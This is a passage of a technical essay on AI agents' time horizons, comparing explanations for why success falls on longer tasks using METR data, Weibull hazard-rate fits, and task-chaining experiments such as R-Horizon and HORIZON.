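METR runs an agent several times on each task, which helps to separate chance slips from steps that the agent can't do. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

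Extra steps alone probably don't explain why GPT-5 always failed some tasks. To have a 50% chance of succeeding in all six attempts, an agent needs about an 89% chance of success on each attempt. To have a 50% chance of failing all six, its chance of success must be about 11%. Under the constant-hazard model, which assigns the same risk to every step, a task would need about 19 times as many steps to lower the chance of success from 89% to 11%. But people took at most twice as long on the longest of these tasks as on the shortest.

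Across the whole collection, Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if an AI's chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes humans and every attempt had been independent.

This is strong evidence against accumulation as the main cause, but it reveals less about the actual cause. An agent may fail every time because one step is beyond it, because it mishandles the same connection between steps on each attempt, or because the task itself is faulty. Consistent success may not reflect skill. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 collection and found that eleven consist of tasks with published solutions, which models may have seen in training.

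Human time also predicts success less well among the longer tasks than across Kwa and colleagues' whole collection, which runs from one second to many hours. When a commenter on shash42's post removed the 66 shortest tasks, the share of the variation in average success that human time explains fell from 83% to 51%. Someone who had helped build the tasks correctly replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this statistic, and that if every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain nothing. The slope hardly changed, since each doubling of human time still cut average success by seven or eight percentage points. Human time therefore matters for these longer tasks, but about half of the variation in average success comes from something else.

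Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects an agent's success rate between 2 and 30 minutes. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent that passes 90% of two-minute tasks would pass only about 21% of 30-minute ones. The accumulation view can explain the flat success rate only if the longer tasks don't take an agent many more steps. That is possible, because METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would build up in stages.

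A task's human time leaves out part of its difficulty because METR counts only successful attempts. A task that everyone finishes in two hours has the same length as one that a quarter of people finish in two hours while the rest give up. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting the failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Other kinds of work

The largest gaps are between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fitted the same type of curve to nine existing tests with public scores, using measured or estimated times for how long the questions take people. The leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were far shorter for computer use, which two of the nine tests covered: OSWorld, where an agent operates a desktop computer from images of the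 screen, and WebArena, where it works through websites.

The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A click is about as small as a step can be, so these failures reflect the difficulty of individual steps. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, as METR points out, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure as text. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* adds that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, at a time when the best systems completed a little over 40%. The same systems could find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Agents have improved since 2025, but a single figure in hours couldn't have described both abilities then.

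Models' success at answering questions about videos also falls slowly as the videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this trend, METR estimated that its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger effect of length, METR ran a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of footage needed to answer them. Each doubling of that length lowered success by less than one percentage point, and the uncertainty range included no effect.

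The video results are weak evidence against the accumulation view. METR suspects that a question about an hour of film still requires the viewer to connect only a few moments, so the number of steps doesn't grow with the film. The length of a video also doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer, because they can skip ahead. The results are a reason not to measure difficulty by the size of the input.

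The programming results are harder to rebut. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of competition programming problems, AI success falls much more steeply with human time than it does on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the hard problems there are harder "in ways other than simply being longer". SWE-Lancer shows no link between a job's price and AI success, but this is weaker evidence because price may reflect urgency as much as hours. Outside software, human time can be an even weaker predictor of success. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time did little to predict AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. Even within AI research at one company, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates ranging from 79% on one kind of work to 25% on another.

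### Whether difficulty is a length at all

A 2025 LessWrong essay, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, goes further, arguing that difficulty is not a function of time. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Tasks are also hard in different ways. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is physically difficult, factoring an enormous number is computationally difficult, and persuading a hostile leader to end a war is difficult in another way. The essay makes the same argument about software, where tasks range from making a webpage to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress on the easy tasks may reveal little about when systems will manage the hard ones.

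Commenters on the essay offered several defences. One compared METR's chart to language model scaling laws, arguing that a trend can be reliable without a theory behind it, since nobody could have deduced that lower prediction error would bring so many useful skills. Another saw human time as the simplest available summary of the mental moves a solver makes. The summary is rough because a solver may miss an easier route, and because a contest problem becomes easy for anyone with the right tool.

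The comparison with scaling laws supports the trend line better than it supports hours as the unit. If difficulty comes in many kinds, an agent's horizon can keep doubling on METR's tasks while its ability at some other kind of work barely improves. Within METR's tasks, however, a single scale seems to work. Nguyen and Fithian estimated one ability score for each AI from its successes and failures, without converting the score into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track a general ability at these particular tasks, with hours as a convenient label. That fits METR's description of the horizon as a measure of difficulty better than it fits the idea that the horizon counts steps.

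### If error rates differ by domain

Supporters of accumulation can answer much of this by letting the error rate per step differ between kinds of work. If an agent fails one mouse click in ten and one programming step in a thousand, its horizon would be about seven steps for clicking and about 690 for programming, even though errors accumulate in the same way in both. Growth rates lend this some support. METR found that horizons for computer use were about two years behind those for software but growing about as fast, a pattern that would result if error rates shrank at similar rates from different starting points.

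The table shows how the same agent would do on tasks that mix the two kinds of step, if each step fails or succeeds independently of the others.

| Programming steps | Mouse clicks | Total steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 82% |
| 200 | 10 | 210 | 29% |
| 400 | 10 | 410 | 23% |
| 200 | 20 | 220 | 10% |

The agent is more than twice as likely to complete the 410-step task as the 220-step one. Ten extra clicks lower its chance of success more than 200 extra programming steps do, so predicting its results requires knowing what the steps are as well as how many there are.

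The reply concedes that component difficulty varies, since component difficulty is by definition the chance that an agent fails a given kind of step when it gets that step alone. If that chance can vary a hundredfold between clicking and programming, it can also vary within programming, where breaking a cipher and building a webpage have little in common. Success would then fall with length partly because long tasks have more steps and partly because, if METR's rule works as it seems to, a larger share of those steps is difficult.

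The reply also risks fitting any result, because a separate error rate for each domain can reproduce any horizon after the fact. It predicts something only if researchers first measure the error rate on isolated steps and then compound it over the steps of a task. Domains are also too coarse to explain GPT-5's record. The model reliably completed some tasks and reliably failed others of similar length, all from software and neighbouring fields. To fit that record, the error rate would have to differ from task to task, and a single task's error rate is a measure of how hard that task is.

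## Whether the success curve can reveal the cause

The harder-steps and longer-chains explanations both start from the same curve, on which an agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. A third position is that this curve can't show which explanation is right. On this view, a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, in hours of human work, but doesn't explain why the agent fails at harder ones.

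*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. It describes the resulting horizons as "compact, benchmark-specific success-vs-difficulty summaries" rather than measurements of a mechanism. The horizons depend on whose times serve as the human baseline, on the family of tasks, and on which attempts exist for each model. The paper also fits an exponential decay curve, the shape that a constant hazard rate produces. This curve and the one from METR's method ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size, so assuming a constant hazard rate would have made little difference to the reported results.

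People at METR often describe the measure similarly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need for it. When METR extended the method to other kinds of work in 2025, it left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, each doubling of human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8 on average. The rule requires longer tasks to be harder for AI systems, but it doesn't matter why they are harder.

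If this position is right, nobody should be able to infer the cause of failure from the shape of the curve, but in early 2026 someone appeared to have done so.

### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton (2026) came to METR's data from a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large, long-lived animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wondered whether AI agents might also become tougher the longer they work. A model with a constant hazard rate rules that out from the start, so he fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machine parts wear out:

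S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task with human time t, s stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k controls how the hazard rate changes with task length. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the one Toby Ord proposed in 2025. The hazard rate rises with length when k is above 1, as it does for an ageing car part, and falls when k is below 1, as it does for products that mostly fail early or not at all. Each doubling of t multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(k−1), so at k = 0.6 it drops by about a quarter with each doubling.

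Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the people in METR's study had about 0.37. The table shows what this means for an AI and a person with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of the task | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Typical AI (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
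| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton concluded that models get better as they go on, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. He suggested that people rarely fail once they understand a task well enough to get through its first few minutes, whereas models keep a higher background rate of random failure. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but k showed no relation to model size. When he added METR's newer data in February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had reached about the same s as people, but people still had a lower k.

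He was careful about how much this proved. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. He also warned that human time and difficulty are "basically the same thing in the available data", which is the third position.

The result changed Ord's mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He noted that k clustered around 0.6 across models and had changed little over the years, so progress had come from lowering the hazard rate by a similar factor at every length.

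The revision matters most for very reliable work. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a five-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take people about four minutes. With k = 0.6, the tasks would have to be about 15 seconds long. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the one from METR's logistic curve. He considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before considering the data, but he accepts that the data don't favour it and regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

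### Checking the 50% horizon against the 80% horizon

Comparing a model's 50% and 80% horizons tests whether its hazard rate is constant. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes, which is more than three times the published figure.

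A Weibull curve can match both figures. It needs

(27/289)^k = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

and taking logarithms gives k ≈ 0.48. That is a steeper decline in the hazard rate than Ord's typical value of 0.6, which would put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes.

This adds little independent support for Hamilton, because METR read both figures off one logistic curve. In the notation of METR's formula, the curve has a slope b of 0.58, and the ratio between the two horizons depends only on that slope. A Weibull curve drawn through the 50% and 80% points of any logistic curve always has a k of about 0.82 times b. Typical values of b between 0.8 and 1 therefore give values of k between about 0.65 and 0.82, whatever agents do during a task. Hamilton got a similar range by fitting the individual results instead of METR's curve, but METR's curve was fitted to those same results.

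In its note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and says a flexible curve whose top and bottom could bend separately would be better. It kept the logistic curve partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand.

Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was outstanding but its 80% horizon was only average, so he had expected its k to be close to that of people. Instead, Hamilton's fit gave it a k like that of other AI systems and an s like that of people. Ord suspected noise, and later work supports him. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of METR's method that gives every AI system the same slope, and it predicted held-out tasks better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. Most of the apparent differences in k between models are therefore probably noise too.

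The 80% horizon also depends on whether it is calculated for a task of typical difficulty or from average success over all tasks of a given length. Jonas Moss, a statistician who wrote the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* in February 2026, fitted a model in which tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty. In that model, an agent's success falls more steeply with length on tasks of typical difficulty than it does on average over all tasks. Zhao reports that the choice between the two measures changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The 50% horizon changes much less, because the effects of easier and harder tasks roughly cancel out there.

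### How different tasks can imitate a falling hazard

METR's curve doesn't show what happens "as the task goes on", because METR's method doesn't use the time at which an agent went wrong. The one-hour and four-hour points on the curve also come from different tasks, so the curve shows progress within a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task is like a one-hour task.

Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but there are two kinds of task. The agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. The last column shows what a single constant hazard rate would predict for an agent with the same average success at one hour.

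| Human time | Success, 15-minute half-life | Success, 4-hour half-life | Average | Single constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 20% |
| 4 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 4% |

On short tasks, the average success rate falls quickly because the agent fails more and more of the tasks with the 15-minute half-life. At one hour, it fails nearly all of them, and on longer tasks the average falls only as fast as success on the other half. The hazard rate therefore seems to decline, although it is constant for each kind of task. This agent has a 50% horizon of about 45 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. Someone who knew only these two horizons would calculate a k of 0.75, in the middle of the range Hamilton found for the best models.

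Demographers see the same effect in death rates. If frail people die earlier, the death rate among the survivors can level off or fall even though nobody is getting sturdier. Ord raised this possibility in 2025 but doesn't return to it in his revision.

Zhao proved that any logistic curve with a slope b of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates. The slope is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's is less than a tenth. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate, let the tasks differ in difficulty, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than the value Ord took as evidence of a declining hazard rate.

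Mixtures can even hide a rising hazard rate. Suppose five equally common kinds of task have half-lives of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes. Within each kind, the hazard rate grows in proportion to length, as it would for an agent whose decisions clash more and more often. The average success rate is then 89% at 4 minutes, 69% at 16, 49% at 64, 29% at 256 and 10% at 1,024. A constant hazard rate that gave 49% at 64 minutes would give only 6% at 256. The averages fall so gradually that the hazard rate appears to decline strongly, although it rises within every kind of task.

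Integration is predicted to make hazard rates rise in a single task that gets longer, or across a set of tasks that are equally hard apart from their length. METR's collection is neither, so the gradual fall in its curves doesn't count against integration. It doesn't count against accumulation either, since constant hazard rates can produce the same curves.

Only a steep curve would have been informative, because in Zhao's model the slope can exceed 1 only if the hazard rate rises within tasks. On METR's original collection, 15 of the 32 models with enough data had estimated slopes above 1, including o3 at 1.07 and GPT-5 at 1.11. On the larger collection of January 2026, only one model in 20 did. Zhao gives no error ranges for the slopes, and values so close to 1 would be weak evidence even without the change between collections.

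### How human time converts into difficulty

If a time horizon is a scale of difficulty, we need to check whether each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, as METR assumes. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. All the systems share the curve, which can bend but never turn downwards. The fuller of their two versions also allows tasks that take people the same time to differ in difficulty.

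The curve is close to a straight line except for its flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. To test whether it improved on a straight line, the researchers split METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four, and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The gain came mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems the fitted curves almost coincide, so the correction barely changes the headline figures of 2026.

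Letting a task's difficulty for AI systems differ from its human time changes some of the older horizons. In March, METR listed this as an alternative that seemed relatively unlikely to move results outside its error ranges, but Nguyen and Fithian's new horizons for some of the affected systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

The flat stretch fits poorly with a constant risk of failure per human minute. It doesn't fit a steadily declining risk either, because the risk would have to nearly vanish at two minutes and return at thirty. The pattern is much less surprising if the curve describes a collection of tasks, and the ones METR happened to gather between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard.

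Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions under which a time horizon measures what people take it to measure:

- The tasks should resemble the real work of interest.
- One number for each AI system and one for each task should be enough to predict success.
- Human time should mean the same thing across tasks, and researchers should measure it well.
- Human time should predict difficulty.
- It should predict difficulty in the same way along the whole scale.

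Their analysis assumes the first three conditions and tests only the last two. Human time does well on the fourth condition over the whole collection but badly between 2 and 30 minutes, which is also why it fails the fifth. None of the five concerns why a task is hard, so a collection could meet them all whether its long tasks were hard because of one difficult step, many easy ones, or the connections between them.

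### Working back from results to hours

Task difficulty can also be converted into human time. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how long a task takes people without timing anyone. They pooled AI results from METR's original 170 tasks and other benchmarks, used item response theory to infer how difficult each task was, and compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with their known human times. The logarithm of human time rose almost linearly with difficulty, and difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

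That conversion uses a task's difficulty for AI systems to estimate how long it takes a human. Liu and colleagues applied it to four other tests: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work in 44 occupations) and Cybench (security contests). They report that the estimates agree well with the available human times. The length of the longest tasks that leading models could complete in half of attempts doubled about every six months.

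Liu and colleagues infer the hours from passes and failures alone. Their method fits the idea of a difficulty scale well because it doesn't depend on what the tasks contain. The calculation would be the same, and could succeed, whether long tasks were hard only because they have more steps or only because they require rarer skills.

Liu and colleagues' doubling time is also less independent of METR than it may appear, since they use METR's tasks to convert difficulty into hours. Their straight line is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, which a good overall fit can hide when the tasks range from seconds to many hours. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, the systems' results can't be used to tell them apart, and an estimate in that range could be wrong by a factor of up to 15. Liu and colleagues also left out the Cybench tasks that no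 model solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. The method is therefore weakest for tasks just beyond what the models can do, where human times are most expensive to collect.

### Errors in the human times

All of these curves use human times as if they were exact, although many of METR's values, especially for long tasks, are estimates. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through METR's whole calculation. Random errors widened the error ranges around horizons by only 14%, but a systematic error had a larger effect. If the recorded times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's first 50% horizon could then be about 2 hours or about 11.

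Such an error doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same amount. ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, which would compress the scale where the newest models fall. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this, which would show who attempted which task.

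Errors in the measured task times also distort the shape of the curve. Suppose the only engineer to finish a one-hour task was having a bad day and took three hours. An AI system that easily solves one-hour tasks will then appear to have solved a three-hour one, and an error in the other direction will make it appear to have failed a short one. Many such errors spread successes and failures over a wider range of task lengths, which makes the curve shallower and lowers k. Some of the apparent decline in the hazard rate may therefore come from imprecise timing.

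### Running the same task twice

METR's data include how the same agent does on repeated attempts at the same task, which the success curve leaves out. Zhao used this to look for changes in the hazard rate within tasks.

If an agent's hazard rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both expose the agent to two hours of the same risk. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks. In the example with half-lives of 15 minutes and 4 hours, the agent succeeds on both attempts at a one-hour task 0.4% of the time for one kind and 71% for the other. The average is 36%, which is also its success rate at two hours. If the hazard rate rises within tasks, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first, so two successes at one hour are as likely as one success on a task less than twice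 as long. If the hazard rate falls, the equally likely task is more than twice as long.

For the strongest models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the matching task was a median of only about 1.3 times as long on METR's original collection and 1.4 times as long on the January 2026 collection, which suggests a rising hazard rate. Zhao found no model whose entire error range indicated a falling rate. An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising rate. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

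The result has several weak points. Attempts that METR launched together may have failed together for an outside reason, such as a computer fault, which would make the hazard rate seem to rise. When Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, all five of the strongest models on the original collection still showed a rising rate, but on the January collection only three of the five models that allowed the comparison did. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten strongest models on the January collection had an error range that excluded a constant or falling rate. Correcting for random errors in human times made the rise look stronger, but Zhao warns that the correction would be too large if the errors came from experts' estimates rather than from timing. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding for the paper, though Zhao reports having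 checked the proofs and results.

Even if this finding holds up, it could mean either that agents lose track of long tasks or that long tasks have harder steps. The calculation assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, which people who favour component difficulty deny. If the steps in an eight-hour task are harder as well as more numerous, the chance of failure will grow faster than human time, and the hazard rate will appear to rise even if the agent never loses track of anything. Integration failures would produce the same pattern. Zhao's evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that hazard rates fall as agents work, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. To separate them, Zhao recommends having agents repeatedly attempt the same task at several lengths, and inserting errors on purpose to see whether they recover.

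## Experiments that lengthen a task while its steps stay the same

Each of METR's tasks has a fixed length, but since 2024 several groups have built tasks that can be lengthened. They take a step that a model can do in isolation, repeat it or link it to similar steps, and record how often the model gets the whole chain right. If the added steps are no harder than the original ones, component difficulty can't explain a decline in success. Multiplying the success rates of the single steps helps to distinguish the two remaining explanations, accumulation and integration.

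*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) divides the success rate on the chain by the product of the success rates on its parts. Accumulation alone gives a ratio of 1, and an integration problem gives a lower one. The paper also proves that the ratio can fall below 1 even when the steps are independent, if the success rates come from repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two independent problems half the time, and a tester gives credit if any of four attempts succeeds. The model gets credit for each problem alone 94% of the time, so the product is 88%. It gets credit for the chain only if it solves both problems in the same attempt, which happens at least once in four attempts 68% of the time. The ratio is therefore 0.78. A fair comparison uses the success rates of single attempts.

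### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues used a very simple long task. They gave a model a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary stayed in the model's context and the words arrived in order, so the model needed no outside knowledge or planning.

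The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had to answer without first reasoning in writing. All but the smallest in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, so the models did worse than their first-turn accuracy predicts, which is a sign of an integration problem.

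To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. With a perfect record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect under the same conditions. When the record contained errors, the large models became less accurate too.

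Reasoning removed this self-conditioning. The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with a record of entirely wrong answers as with a record of correct ones. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may have protected them.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models could do in a single answer and still be right 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer without reasoning managed six or fewer. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025, and the newest ones probably do better.

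The design leaves out most of what makes real work difficult. The model never chooses what to do next, and there is only one correct path. When the model gets all the words at once, it can add their values in groups, so the single-answer version isn't really a chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real-world tasks.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests which part of a trivial step fails, using Qwen3 models of the same sizes. It separately scores processing the current item, recognising an item that has appeared before, and keeping a counter that the model writes out and reads back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text into the record hurt the counter far more than it hurt the processing of the current item, a difference that a single score for the whole step would have hidden.

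### Chains of solved problems

Another design links problems that models can already solve. *Scheherazade* (2024), an early example, chained school-level maths word problems. In its harder version, solving a problem requires information from one later in the text.

*R-Horizon* (2025) tested 25 reasoning models this way on maths, programming and web-search problems. In the maths chains, the answer to each problem supplies a number that the next one needs, and the model scores only if it gets every answer right. The table shows some of the results. The AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems. The predicted rates come from multiplying the average single-problem rate by itself, which approximates *R-Horizon*'s method of multiplying the rates of the particular problems in each chain.

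| Model | Problems | One problem alone | Chain length | Predicted by multiplying | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 94% | 5 | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92% | 5 | 67% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87% | 5 | 51% | 25% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 94% | 8 | 59% | 12% |

The first row matches what accumulation predicts, and the other three fall far below it. One model appears in both groups, which is strange because it was almost equally good at the two sets of single problems. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so chance may play a part. The 2025 problems may also require longer reasoning. *R-Horizon* found that errors clustered at output lengths of around 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters and 8,000 to 10,000 for one with 32 billion.

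The models rarely miscalculated the number to pass from one problem to the next, even in long chains. Most errors occurred inside individual problems, and models also often stopped after answering only some of them. They tended to spend too much of their reasoning on the early problems and seldom went back to check an answer. So even when a model carries every value across correctly, its accuracy on a chain can fall below the product of its accuracies on the separate problems, because it uses up its reasoning too early or loses track of how much is left to do.

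Training on chains of problems removed much of the shortfall. The researchers trained R1-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning, once on single problems and once on chains of four.

| Training | One MATH500 problem | Eight in a chain, predicted | Eight in a chain, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

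Training on chains of problems more than quadrupled the model's success on chains of eight, while its accuracy on single problems barely changed. Training on single problems made it better at each step but slightly worse at the chain. This is strong evidence that handling a sequence is a separate skill, at least for a small model on school maths. The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, where success on pairs rose from 3.5% to 8.1%.

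*h1* (2025) makes a similar argument about training. It proposes that success on a chain depends both on reliability at single steps and on separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, that practice on single problems can't teach. A model weak in those skills almost never completes a long chain, so training that rewards only the final answer gives it very little to learn from.

### Longer tasks for agents

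In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to do the same for agents that act on websites and computers. They introduced HORIZON, a set of tasks whose length doesn't depend on the agent attempting them. They define a task's length as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. An agent that takes 50 because it keeps failing at one of them is still doing an eight-action task, so failed runs don't inflate the task's length.

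Wang and colleagues then lengthened tasks in two ways. The first inserts steps that even an ideal agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check between two commands. The second joins separate tasks into one, which adds some coordination, such as checking that a robot hasn't knocked over one stack of cubes while building another. They plotted success against compositional depth, their term for the number of subgoals or decision points in a task.

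The study ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 3,100 times on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms. In every area, success held up at first and then dropped sharply as tasks got longer. The drop came after very small extensions for website tasks, and later for operating-system and database tasks. The robot results are the most complete. The predicted columns assume that each level adds one subtask as hard as the first.

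| Level | GPT-5-mini, predicted | GPT-5-mini, actual | Claude Sonnet 4, predicted | Claude Sonnet 4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | | 93% | | 96% |
| 2 | 86% | 41% | 93% | 26% |
| 3 | 79% | 26% | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 74% | 7% | 86% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues write that even a small error rate per step compounds across dependent steps until the agent nearly always fails. Success rates in their robot tasks fall too fast for compounding alone to explain. At GPT-5-mini's success rate on the shortest tasks, it would take about 34 independent subtasks to bring success down to 7%.

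Integration may not account for the whole gap, however. In the robot tasks, the agent writes its complete plan before the simulator carries it out, so it can't see whether a cube has slipped and correct for it. Nobody tested the added subtasks alone, and placing one cube on another may be harder than picking one up. The samples are also small. The published averages and spreads match nine tasks per level, each run three times.

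The website and operating-system tasks have a different weakness. To ensure that the original tasks were solvable, Wang and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-5-mini scored perfectly in a baseline run. Some of these successes will have been lucky. If the model's true success rate on the selected tasks were 90%, a job made of five of them would succeed only 59% of the time, even without any integration problem.

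Wang and colleagues also asked why the agents failed. They defined seven types of failure:

- missing or mishandling a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- forgetting a constraint that is still in the record
- building on an earlier mistake
- losing information because the record has outgrown the model's memory

They consider the last three types typical of long tasks and the others common in short ones too. A language model read the failed runs and assigned each one or more types. To check the labels, two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84.

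Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. The memory failures fit the integration explanation, but forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures. Planning failures are harder to classify. A longer task needs a longer plan, and writing that plan is a single step that may be too hard for the agent. That would be a failure of component difficulty.

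Some of the labels also look doubtful. According to the commentary on three of the published operating-system examples, the agent abandons its work to run an unrelated command that counts the files in the system folder /etc. In a fourth example, the agent's final answer is the same count. Since the count appears in all four runs, it was probably part of the assignment. If so, the agents may have skipped or botched an earlier step, which is a different failure from drifting off the task.

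### Chains that do better than predicted

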